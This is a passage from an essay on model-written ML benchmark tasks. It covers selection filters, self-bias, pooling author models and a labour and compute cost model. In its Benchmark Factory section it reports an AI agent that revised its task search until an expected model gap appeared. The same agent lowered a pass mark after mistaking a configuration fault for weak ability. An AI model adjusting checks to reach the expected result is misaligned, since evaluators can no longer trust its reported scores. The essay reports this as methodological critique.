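Models write English and Python well, so a model that writes a task should gain little advantage on it from distinctive wording. But Xu and colleagues link self-bias to the narrow patterns that models fall back on when they work on things they do poorly. A model writing tasks about an unfamiliar research area might also fall back on such patterns, and models already repeat themselves when asked for research ideas.

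### Keeping only the tasks that a model can solve

The way tasks are selected can favour a model even if no individual task does. In MLE-Smith, Qiang and colleagues used GPT-5 to generate 807 candidate tasks. One of their checks gives a GPT-5 agent up to ten steps on each task and keeps the task only if the agent's score shows it has learned something from the data. This removes broken tasks, but also any sound task that GPT-5 can't make progress on in ten steps. After all the checks, 606 tasks remained.

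An invented example shows the effect on scores. Suppose an author model drafts 100 sound tasks. Half of them need careful tuning of a known method, and the other half need a new idea. Model A solves 80% of the tuning tasks and 10% of the others. Model B solves 60% and 30%. Both models therefore solve 45% overall. The pipeline keeps only tasks that a model solved in one attempt, and then both models try the kept tasks afresh:

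| Tasks kept | Share that need a new idea | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| Those that A solved | 11% | 72% | 57% |
| Those that B solved | 33% | 57% | 50% |
| Those that either solved | 29% | 60% | 51% |

Assuming that tasks of the same kind are equally hard and that attempts are independent, model A scores 16 points higher than an equally good model B when A selects the tasks. A still comes out ahead when B selects them, because the tuning tasks are also easier for B, so it keeps more of them. Using a different model as the solver therefore reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

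The remedy is to get the reference solution from somewhere other than a model's own attempt, so that the evaluator can keep sound tasks that no model solves.

### Keeping only the tasks that a model fails

Evaluators who want hard tasks may be tempted to do the opposite and keep only the tasks that the author model fails. This concentrates broken tasks, because a model fails those however good it is. Let b be the share of drafted tasks that are broken so that no solution passes, and s the share of sound tasks that the model solves. Then:

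share of unsolved tasks that are broken = b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − s))

If 10% of tasks are broken and the model solves 60% of the sound ones, then out of 100 tasks it fails 10 broken ones and 36 sound ones. The broken tasks make up 10/46, or 22%, of the unsolved set. The share rises quickly as the model improves:

| Share of drafts that are broken | Model solves 60% of sound tasks | Model solves 90% of sound tasks |
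|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 53% |
| 30% | 52% | 81% |

The second row uses OpenAI's estimated fault rate for SWE-bench Pro, although some of those faults let wrong solutions pass and so wouldn't cause failures. The high fault rate in OpenAI's audit of tasks that o3 had trouble solving fits this pattern.

The model solves tasks with leaked answers, so a filter for hard tasks removes them and a filter for solved tasks keeps them. The second filter also keeps tasks whose graders accept everything. An evaluator who filters on the model's result should therefore check the kept tasks for the faults that the filter lets through.

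### Reading ML-AutoResearch's difficulty table

Cai and colleagues sorted their 555 tasks by how GPT-5, which had also written them, did over repeated runs:

| GPT-5's results | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently beats the baseline | 175 | 31.5% |
| Beats the baseline in some runs | 185 | 33.3% |
| Submits valid solutions but never beats the baseline | 123 | 22.2% |
| Never submits a valid solution | 72 | 13.0% |

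GPT-5 beat the baseline at least once on 360 tasks, and on 185 of those it succeeded in some runs but not others. These mixed results support Cai and colleagues' view that the tasks reach the boundary of GPT-5's ability. A run that beats the baseline shows that an improvement is possible (or that the task has a shortcut), and the other runs show that GPT-5 doesn't always find it.

The 72 tasks with no valid solution are much weaker evidence, because some may be broken so that no submission could get a score. If 5% of the 555 tasks were broken in this way, they would make up about 28 of the 72, or 39%. If 10% were broken, they would make up 77%.

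Two details are also suspicious. First, the starter code is supposed to produce a valid submission as it stands, so GPT-5 could have got a score by running the baseline and submitting the result. It is strange that GPT-5 never managed this on these tasks, unless Cai and colleagues don't count it as a solution. Second, the target was 256 runs per task, or about 142,000 in total, but the paper reports only about 34,000 trajectories, an average of 61 per task. Cai and colleagues say that runs failed because of grader timeouts, overloaded file systems and unstable containers. If these problems were common, some tasks may look impossible because the computing environment didn't work.

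Running the unmodified starter code on each of the 72 tasks would settle much of this without using a model. A task whose baseline can't get a score is broken. For the 123 tasks where GPT-5 never beat the baseline, someone would also have to check whether the baseline leaves room for improvement.

The table also covers only tasks that survived an earlier filter, which discarded 359 candidates because GPT-5 couldn't produce working files for them. Research that needs unusual software or a complicated set-up is probably over-represented among those candidates, so the table shows the boundary only within the kind of work GPT-5 can package.

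### Using several author models

Pooling tasks from several author models reduces self-bias, because each model writes only a fraction of the tasks. Yuan and colleagues combined pooling with three changes to how the models write questions. Each author model sees the others' topic lists before choosing its own topics, rewords questions written by the others, and reviews its answer key after seeing how the other models answered. Finally, an algorithm decides how many questions to take from each author model.

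The results on mathematics, averaged over many combinations of author and reference models, were:

| Method | Self-bias | Correlation with the human-written benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One author model | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| With the three changes | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| With the changes and equal pooling | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| With the changes and weighted pooling | 0.014 | 0.94 |

Most of the reduction in self-bias comes from pooling questions written by different models, which mainly dilutes the bias. With three author models, each model writes a third of the questions, so a self-bias of 0.100 should fall to about 0.033. Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031 with three authors and equal pooling, and 0.008 with seven. The full method used about 30% more tokens, which is a small increase for a benchmark that people will use repeatedly.

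With three author models, the weighting lowered self-bias only from 0.031 to 0.030. It may also be a poor choice for research tasks, because an author model gets more weight if its questions rank the tested models the same way the pooled benchmark does. If one author model wrote tasks that measured an ability the others had overlooked, the algorithm would take fewer of those tasks.

Pooling can't remove a preference that all the author models share. In the invented example, both models found the tuning tasks easier, so pooling the tasks each had solved would still leave too few that need a new idea. Yuan and colleagues could check for shared preferences because good human-written benchmarks exist for mathematics and language. They found high correlations with those benchmarks, which is reassuring for those subjects.

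Having other models solve the tasks can also expose mistakes in the answer key. When each author model reviewed its key against the others' answers, the share of correct answers rose modestly, from 87.7% to 89.2%, though the author model still decided the final answers. For an ML task, the test solution written from the specification alone should come from another developer's model, which is less likely to make the same unstated choices as the author model.

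### Checking against tasks that people made

Comparison with a human-made benchmark can reveal a bias that all the author models share. Qiang and colleagues ran eight models on 50 of their generated tasks and on 50 human-made tasks from MLE-Dojo. They gave each model an Elo rating, which is based on how often it beats the others and averages about 1,000:

| Model | Human-made tasks | Generated tasks | Generated tasks on text and tables only |
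|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1255 | 1180 | 1001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1147 | 1079 | 1009 |
| o4-mini | 1068 | 1098 | 1084 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning) | 1065 | 1059 | 1029 |
| o3-mini | 1012 | 1003 | 1018 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat) | 991 | 1030 | 1066 |
| GPT-4o | 777 | 809 | 932 |
| GPT-4o mini | 687 | 742 | 862 |

The two overall ratings have a correlation of 0.982, and Qiang and colleagues conclude that the generated tasks closely reflect human-designed ones. The correlation is high partly because the models range widely in ability, and almost any sensible benchmark would put GPT-4o mini last. It falls to 0.92 without the two GPT-4o models, and to 0.73 among the five models in the middle of the ranking on human-designed tasks.

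The last column is more worrying. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on human-made tasks involving text and on those involving tables, but sixth of eight on the generated tasks. Text and tables are also the most common kinds of data in the generated tasks. Each category contains few tasks, so the difference in rank could be due to chance, but the overall correlation doesn't show it.

These results can't show whether the tasks favour GPT-5, which wrote them, because GPT-5 wasn't one of the eight models. Three of the four OpenAI models did rate higher on the generated tasks, while both Gemini models fell by about 70 points. Much of this could be because the generated tasks separate strong and weak models less, which pulls every rating towards the middle. That doesn't explain o4-mini, which was already above average and still gained 30 points, but a gain of that size could easily be noise.

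The two sets of tasks being compared are also similar, since MLE-Smith builds competition-style tasks from Kaggle datasets. Agreement between them is good evidence that a model can write Kaggle-style tasks, but weaker evidence that it can write research tasks, for which few human-made benchmarks exist.

### Checking against models that the author never saw

*EVALBUILDER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can build a cheap benchmark that ranks models in the same order as an expensive one. Each agent had 16 hours to write about 50 short tasks and a grader. It could see how seven models had scored on the expensive benchmark, query those models and revise its tasks to bring the two rankings closer together. The researchers then collected new answers from those seven models and from three held-out models that the agent could not query.

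On average, the new benchmark put 53% of model pairs in the right order, and guessing would get about half right. The results ranged from 40.5% to 68.9% across five agents and two expensive benchmarks. Part of the difficulty is that short questions had to stand in for long software tasks, which a generated ML task doesn't have to do.

The gap between visible and held-out models is more relevant here. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's replacement for SWE-bench Verified ordered 70% of the visible pairs correctly, but only 14% of the pairs with a held-out model (3 of 22), apparently because it had fitted the quirks of the visible models. A benchmark can also fit the particular answers it was tuned on. GLM-5.2's replacement for SWE-bench Verified reached 75% on visible pairs during tuning, partly because GLM-5.2 tried seven ways of weighting the parts of its grader. With fresh answers from the same models, the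 final benchmark ordered 55% of those pairs correctly.

Other agents did as well or better on pairs with held-out models. Claude Opus 4.7 got 75% of these pairs right for one of the two benchmarks. But it was also one of the three held-out models, so if its tasks favoured it, that could have raised or lowered the figure. Zhu and colleagues don't separate out this self-bias.

An evaluator who revises drafted tasks after seeing scores should leave at least one model out of the trial runs entirely. If the revised tasks separate the trial models well but give strange results for the held-out model, the revisions probably fitted the tasks too closely to the trial models.

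### Requiring the expected order

*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes an AI agent that selects code changes Meta's engineers have already made and turns them into benchmark tasks. The agent accepts a set of tasks only if models from a stronger tier pass at least 5 percentage points more of them than models from a weaker tier, and if every model passes between 10% and 85%. Otherwise it changes the set and tries again.

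This rule can build the expected answer into the benchmark. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 70% of tasks and the supposedly weaker Sonnet 4.6 passed 68%. The agent then rewrote its search to find larger code changes, which replaced 81 of the 96 tasks, and Opus 4.7 passed 67% of the new set while Sonnet 4.6 passed 59%. Larger changes may well test ability better, but the final benchmark isn't evidence that Opus 4.7 is better than Sonnet 4.6, because the agent kept revising the search until the gap between them widened.

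Shahidi and colleagues call this risk capability-alignment bias and limit it in several ways. The agent changes which tasks it searches for before it adjusts the pass mark, and it can't change the grader or the expected order of the models to fit the results. It may drop an individual task only if the task is defective, so tasks on which a weaker model beats a stronger one can stay. When other evidence showed that Sonnet 4.6 was at least as good as Opus 4.6, the researchers put the two in the same tier.

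They also tested the five finished benchmarks on comparisons not used to build them. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%. Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% with high reasoning effort and 54.4% with low effort. The effort result is more convincing because GPT-5.5 was also the grader and might have favoured its own work. Both results suggest the benchmarks measure more than the quirks of the models that shaped them.

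The acceptance rule also rejected benchmarks that the researchers had broken on purpose, such as one with trivially small code changes. When they shuffled the model labels so that no true order existed, at most 1.4% of simulated benchmarks passed within five attempts. In a later test on only 52 tasks, however, the rule rejected the real grader. The researchers had to use a looser version of the rule, fixed in advance, to separate the real grader from five broken ones.

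A fault that lowers every model's score by the same amount doesn't change how the models rank, so this method can't detect it. Engineers who reviewed 30 of the tasks rated six poor, mostly because the descriptions were unclear or left out something the grader required. The grader gave five clearly wrong verdicts, all of them failing verdicts on such tasks.

The agent could also mistake a technical fault for a lack of ability. One model scored 0% because its name was wrong in the settings. The agent concluded that the model was weak and lowered the pass mark from 80 to 60. The researchers later had to withdraw that benchmark, and they now require a check that the runs worked before anyone interprets a score.

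For ML research tasks, an expected ranking of models is more useful as a reason to check for errors than as a requirement. Evaluators often want to find out whether a newer model really is better at research, and they can't do that with a benchmark that was required to rank it higher. If a much weaker model wins, someone should look for a leak or a broken grader, and the result should stand if they find neither.

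### Measuring self-bias in a small suite

An evaluator with two author models can estimate self-bias without any human-made tasks. Suppose that two models each write half of a suite and both attempt all of it (the scores are invented):

| | Tasks that A wrote | Tasks that B wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's score | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Model B's score | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Model A outscores Model B by 0.08 on tasks A wrote and by 0.02 on tasks B wrote. If self-bias explains the difference, the two models' self-biases add up to 0.06, an average of 0.03. Because the method compares leads, it doesn't matter if one model's tasks are harder. The method can't detect drift that helps both models equally.

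Research suites are usually too small for this. If the gap between the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.3, then with 20 tasks from each author the estimate of 0.06 has a standard error of about 0.095. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 would take 200 tasks from each author. A small suite can't show that self-bias is absent, so it is more practical to limit what the author model decides.

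The loss-curve task does this fairly well, because the question, the true values and the reference solution all come from the researcher. The main remaining risk is that the author model may have built unstated assumptions into the specification and the grader. The researcher can look for them by giving the specification to a model from another developer and asking it to list every assumption it has to make. If the list includes the choice of metric, for example, the specification needs a sentence stating which metric to use.

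## Counting the labour saved

Limiting what the author model decides also limits how much work it saves. In the loss-curve task, the model still does a lot of routine work: reading 200 training logs into one table, writing the baseline, setting up the container and putting the specification into words.

When a model drafts the task, the researcher still has to decide that predicting final losses is worth testing and know that the predictions must work for new configurations. People still have to attempt the task if the laboratory wants a human baseline. Using a model also creates work that writing by hand doesn't, such as reading drafts that turn out to be useless, correcting unfamiliar code and keeping the pipeline running.

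Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe a similar division of work in *AgentSWE*, a benchmark of 25 tasks in which a coding agent must build, extend or improve another AI agent. The researchers designed each task, and GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the requirement documents, test cases and scoring rubrics, which the researchers then reviewed and revised. Twenty of the tasks have eight cases each and the other five use cases from existing benchmarks, so the model's drafts included about 160 cases and 20 rubrics. The statement on AI use gives no hours, so it doesn't show whether reviewing the cases took less time than writing them would have.

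In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), professionals draft each task from their own work, using real input files. An agent checks the draft against criteria that experts wrote, then attempts the task through the interface that a tested model would use. Two reviewers must accept each task, and 120 tasks passed. Using the agent could save a good deal of testing, but it saves no writing time.

### What people have timed

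No published work seems to compare how long people take to write ML research tasks with and without a model's help. The closest controlled timings are for annotation, where people label texts, and those timings conflict.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), suggested labels from GPT-4 or Llama did not speed up annotators, although the researchers had predicted they would. The assisted annotators also had to rate each suggestion, which may have hidden a small saving. *AnnoABSA* (2026) reports that suggestions cut annotation time by 30.5%, based on only eight pairs of timings.

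Writing a research task is a far bigger job than labelling a text, so neither result is a good guide to how much labour a model would save in writing tasks. But in both jobs, people using a model check its work instead of doing the work themselves, and checking isn't always faster.

An (2026), in *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research*, recorded how one researcher spent about 80 hours on a project to generate exam questions. The researcher used AI agents to extract 1,071 multiple-choice questions from the SAT, a US university admissions test, and match them to passages in open textbooks. Two models, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then each wrote about as many new ones. The hours were roughly:

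| Work | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the research | 8 | 10% |
| Getting and formatting the data | 10 | 12.5% |
| Building and running the pipeline | 42 | 52.5% |
| Designing the evaluation and analysing results | 12 | 15% |
| Quality control and interpretation | 8 | 10% |

The researcher wrote no questions, and more than half the time went on the machinery that produced them. API charges were only $62.

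It would be dangerous to copy the small share of labour spent on quality control. Eight hours for some 2,100 generated questions is under 14 seconds each, and those hours also covered checking scripts and interpreting the findings. Even one minute of human attention per question would have taken about 36 hours. The models that wrote the questions did most of the grading, using a rubric drafted by an AI system. They gave high average scores, but the lowest were for whether a question tests a skill in depth.

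One paper estimates that its project would have taken a doctoral student about six months without AI, but acknowledges that this is a guess made afterwards. The estimate includes eight weeks for writing and reviewing the questions, so a project without AI would presumably have involved much more human review.

### Machine hours and human hours

Several papers report large savings by comparing a pipeline's running time with people's working time. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) reports that building a benchmark takes one week and $1.34 in API charges, compared with months for manual benchmarks. That price excludes human labour, so it doesn't measure how much labour the pipeline saved.

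*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents SessionFarmer, which turns records of programmers working with coding agents into software tasks. SessionFarmer needed an average of 1.77 "active worker hours" per finished task. The paper compares this with the 40 hours per task that Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* gives for a benchmark written by software maintainers. However, SessionFarmer's workers are machines, and the 1.77 hours exclude the time programmers had already spent choosing each problem and producing a solution.

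In SessionFarmer, where a model does the drafting, checks and the revisions they led to used 69% of the recorded tokens. In a sample of 30 tasks whose tests needed changes after a trial solution, the first drafts of the tests caught every deliberately broken solution for only 10 tasks. Writing and refining the tests for these 30 tasks took 6.4 times as many tokens as writing them once.

Even then, the finished tests rejected 34% of one model's solutions that GPT-6 Astra had judged correct, and 49% of another's. The tests for these tasks had already caused trouble, so the rates for the whole benchmark may be lower. But anyone planning to publish scores would still have to spend time on the graders after the pipeline had finished.

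*BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) builds software benchmarks from a researcher's written description, taking an average of 36 minutes and $0.79 per instance. It produced 198 of the 200 instances requested, and 180 of these matched their source, the description and the expected outcome. Each valid instance therefore costs $0.87, but someone has to find the 18 invalid ones. Bouzenia and Pradel also inspected 40 instances by hand and found defective check scripts in six.

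### Why acceptance rates don't compare

A natural way to estimate the human work is to look up how many candidates other pipelines keep. The published rates vary enormously:

| Pipeline | Kept | Rate | Main reasons for dropping the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-AutoResearch | 555 of 1,000 topics | 56% | No suitable dataset, or no working code |
| SessionFarmer, late stages | 242 of 338 work episodes | 72% | Faulty descriptions, solutions or tests |
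| SessionFarmer, from the start | 242 of 2,708 clusters of work | 9% | No relevant conversation or no suitable task |
| Trace2Eval | 129 of 300 requests | 43% | Failed screening, or didn't fit the desired mix |
| ResearchGym | 5 of 90 papers | 6% | People wanted only a few |

The two SessionFarmer rows describe the same 242 tasks. The rate falls from 72% to 9% because the count in the second row starts before the early filters. Both figures are correct, but reporting only the later stages can make a pipeline look eight times as productive.

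*Trace2Eval*'s selection rate depends partly on quotas. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) started with about 20,000 sessions of people using coding agents and identified 14,603 as related to coding. An algorithm picked 300 whose mix of subjects and users matched the whole. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then voted five times on whether to keep each one, judging whether the task was clear, hard enough and possible to reconstruct. People reviewed only the close votes. The final selection of 129 also had to preserve the mix, so it may have left out good tasks of kinds already well represented.

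A high acceptance rate can also mean that the checks are weak, as in ML-AutoResearch. When Bouzenia and Pradel gave their descriptions to OpenAI's Codex without their pipeline, it delivered all 200 instances, but only 10 (5%) met all the criteria. Counting every delivered instance as accepted would have given an acceptance rate of 100%.

The number of rejected candidates also depends on how many submissions a pipeline allows. SessionFarmer allows a task description three submissions before dropping the task. A pipeline that allowed only one would reject more candidates, even with the same author model.

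To estimate labour, a laboratory needs to know what share of the candidates *reviewed by a person* end up in the benchmark. None of the rates in the table measures this. A machine can discard thousands of candidates without taking any of a researcher's time, but each bad draft that reaches the researcher may take hours.

### A cost model

The hours of human work per accepted task are roughly:

hours per accepted task = review hours per candidate / acceptance rate + fixing + baselining

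Fixing means correcting an accepted draft and repeating its tests. Baselining means having people attempt the finished task. Suppose that review takes 3 hours per candidate, fixing takes 6, baselining takes 8, and writing the same task by hand takes 40. The handwritten task also needs baselining, which brings its total to 48 hours. The 40 hours matches Cognition's figure and falls within the three days to two weeks that Wu and colleagues needed for each task's workspace and evaluation code.

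| Candidates accepted | Review | Fixing and baselining | Total | Compared with 48 by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 6 | 14 | 20 | Saves 28 |
| One in four | 12 | 14 | 26 | Saves 22 |
| One in ten | 30 | 14 | 44 | Saves 4 |
| One in fifteen | 45 | 14 | 59 | Costs 11 more |

Setting the two totals equal gives the break-even rate, where a is the acceptance rate:

3/a + 6 + 8 = 40 + 8

a = 3/34 ≈ 9%

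Below that rate, the researcher would do better to write the task by hand. If no draft is good enough, as METR's staff reportedly found with model-designed evaluations, all the review time is wasted.

Baselining takes the same time whether or not a model drafts the task, so it doesn't affect the break-even rate, but it lowers the percentage of labour saved. At a rate of one in four, drafting with a model saves 22 of 48 hours, or 46%. With RE-Bench's roughly 80 hours of human attempts per environment, it would save 22 of 120 hours, or 18%.

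The result depends most on the review time. Three hours is enough to read the files and run some tests, but not enough for someone to work through a long task from the prompt alone, which METR required. If review takes 8 hours, the break-even acceptance rate rises to 24%, and accepting one candidate in four saves only 2 hours.

The reviewer can avoid much of this work by rejecting bad candidates early. Suppose that one candidate in fifteen is good, and that a half-hour look is enough to discard ten of the others. Quick looks at all fifteen take 7.5 hours and full reviews of the remaining five take 15 hours, so the total falls from 59 hours to 36.5. An automated audit can help the reviewer decide which candidates to read first, since it costs well under a dollar per task even with five models.

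The formula leaves out the time needed to build and run the pipeline, which the laboratory has to spread over all the accepted tasks. The 42 hours in An's pilot come to just over a minute for each generated exam question. The same 42 hours would add 2.1 hours per task to a benchmark of 20 research tasks, or 8.4 to a benchmark of five. A pipeline for research tasks would probably take longer to build, because it has to run experiments as well as generate text. If it took 400 hours and each accepted task saved 22, the laboratory would need 19 accepted tasks to recover that time.

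A small benchmark may therefore not need a pipeline. Suppose the researcher spends 4 hours choosing and stating a question, has a model draft the files, then spends 3 hours reviewing them and 12 fixing them. With 8 hours of baselining, the total is 27 hours, almost the same as the pipeline's 26 at one in four. The researcher spends more time on fixes because there is no second draft to fall back on, but every hour goes towards a task that somebody already wants. I would choose this arrangement for a first set of five or ten tasks.

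### Adding compute

Validation runs cost money rather than working time, and the laboratory pays for them on rejected candidates too. If it runs every candidate before review, the compute cost per accepted task is:

compute per accepted task = cost of validation runs per candidate / acceptance rate

For small tasks, compute costs little compared with review. Four GPU-hours per candidate cost $10 at an assumed $2.50 an hour, or $150 per accepted task if one candidate in fifteen is accepted. The 45 hours of review would cost $4,500 at $100 an hour.

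Drafting tasks with a model can cost more than it saves when the tasks involve large training runs. Suppose one run uses eight GPUs for eight hours, which costs $160, and the laboratory runs the baseline and the reference solution with three seeds each. Those six runs cost $960 per candidate, or $3,840 per accepted task if one in four candidates is accepted. A hand-written task needs the six runs only once, so drafting with a model adds $2,880 in compute. It saves 22 hours of labour, worth $2,200, so the laboratory loses $680 on each accepted task.

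Reviewing tasks before running them at full size removes most of this cost. A short run on a fraction of the data is enough to find code that crashes, and the reviewer can reject tasks that nobody wants without seeing full-size results. If only accepted tasks get the six full runs, the compute cost falls to about $960 per task, the same as for a task written by hand. Some faults appear only at full size, though, so the laboratory will occasionally discard a task after paying for both the review and the runs.
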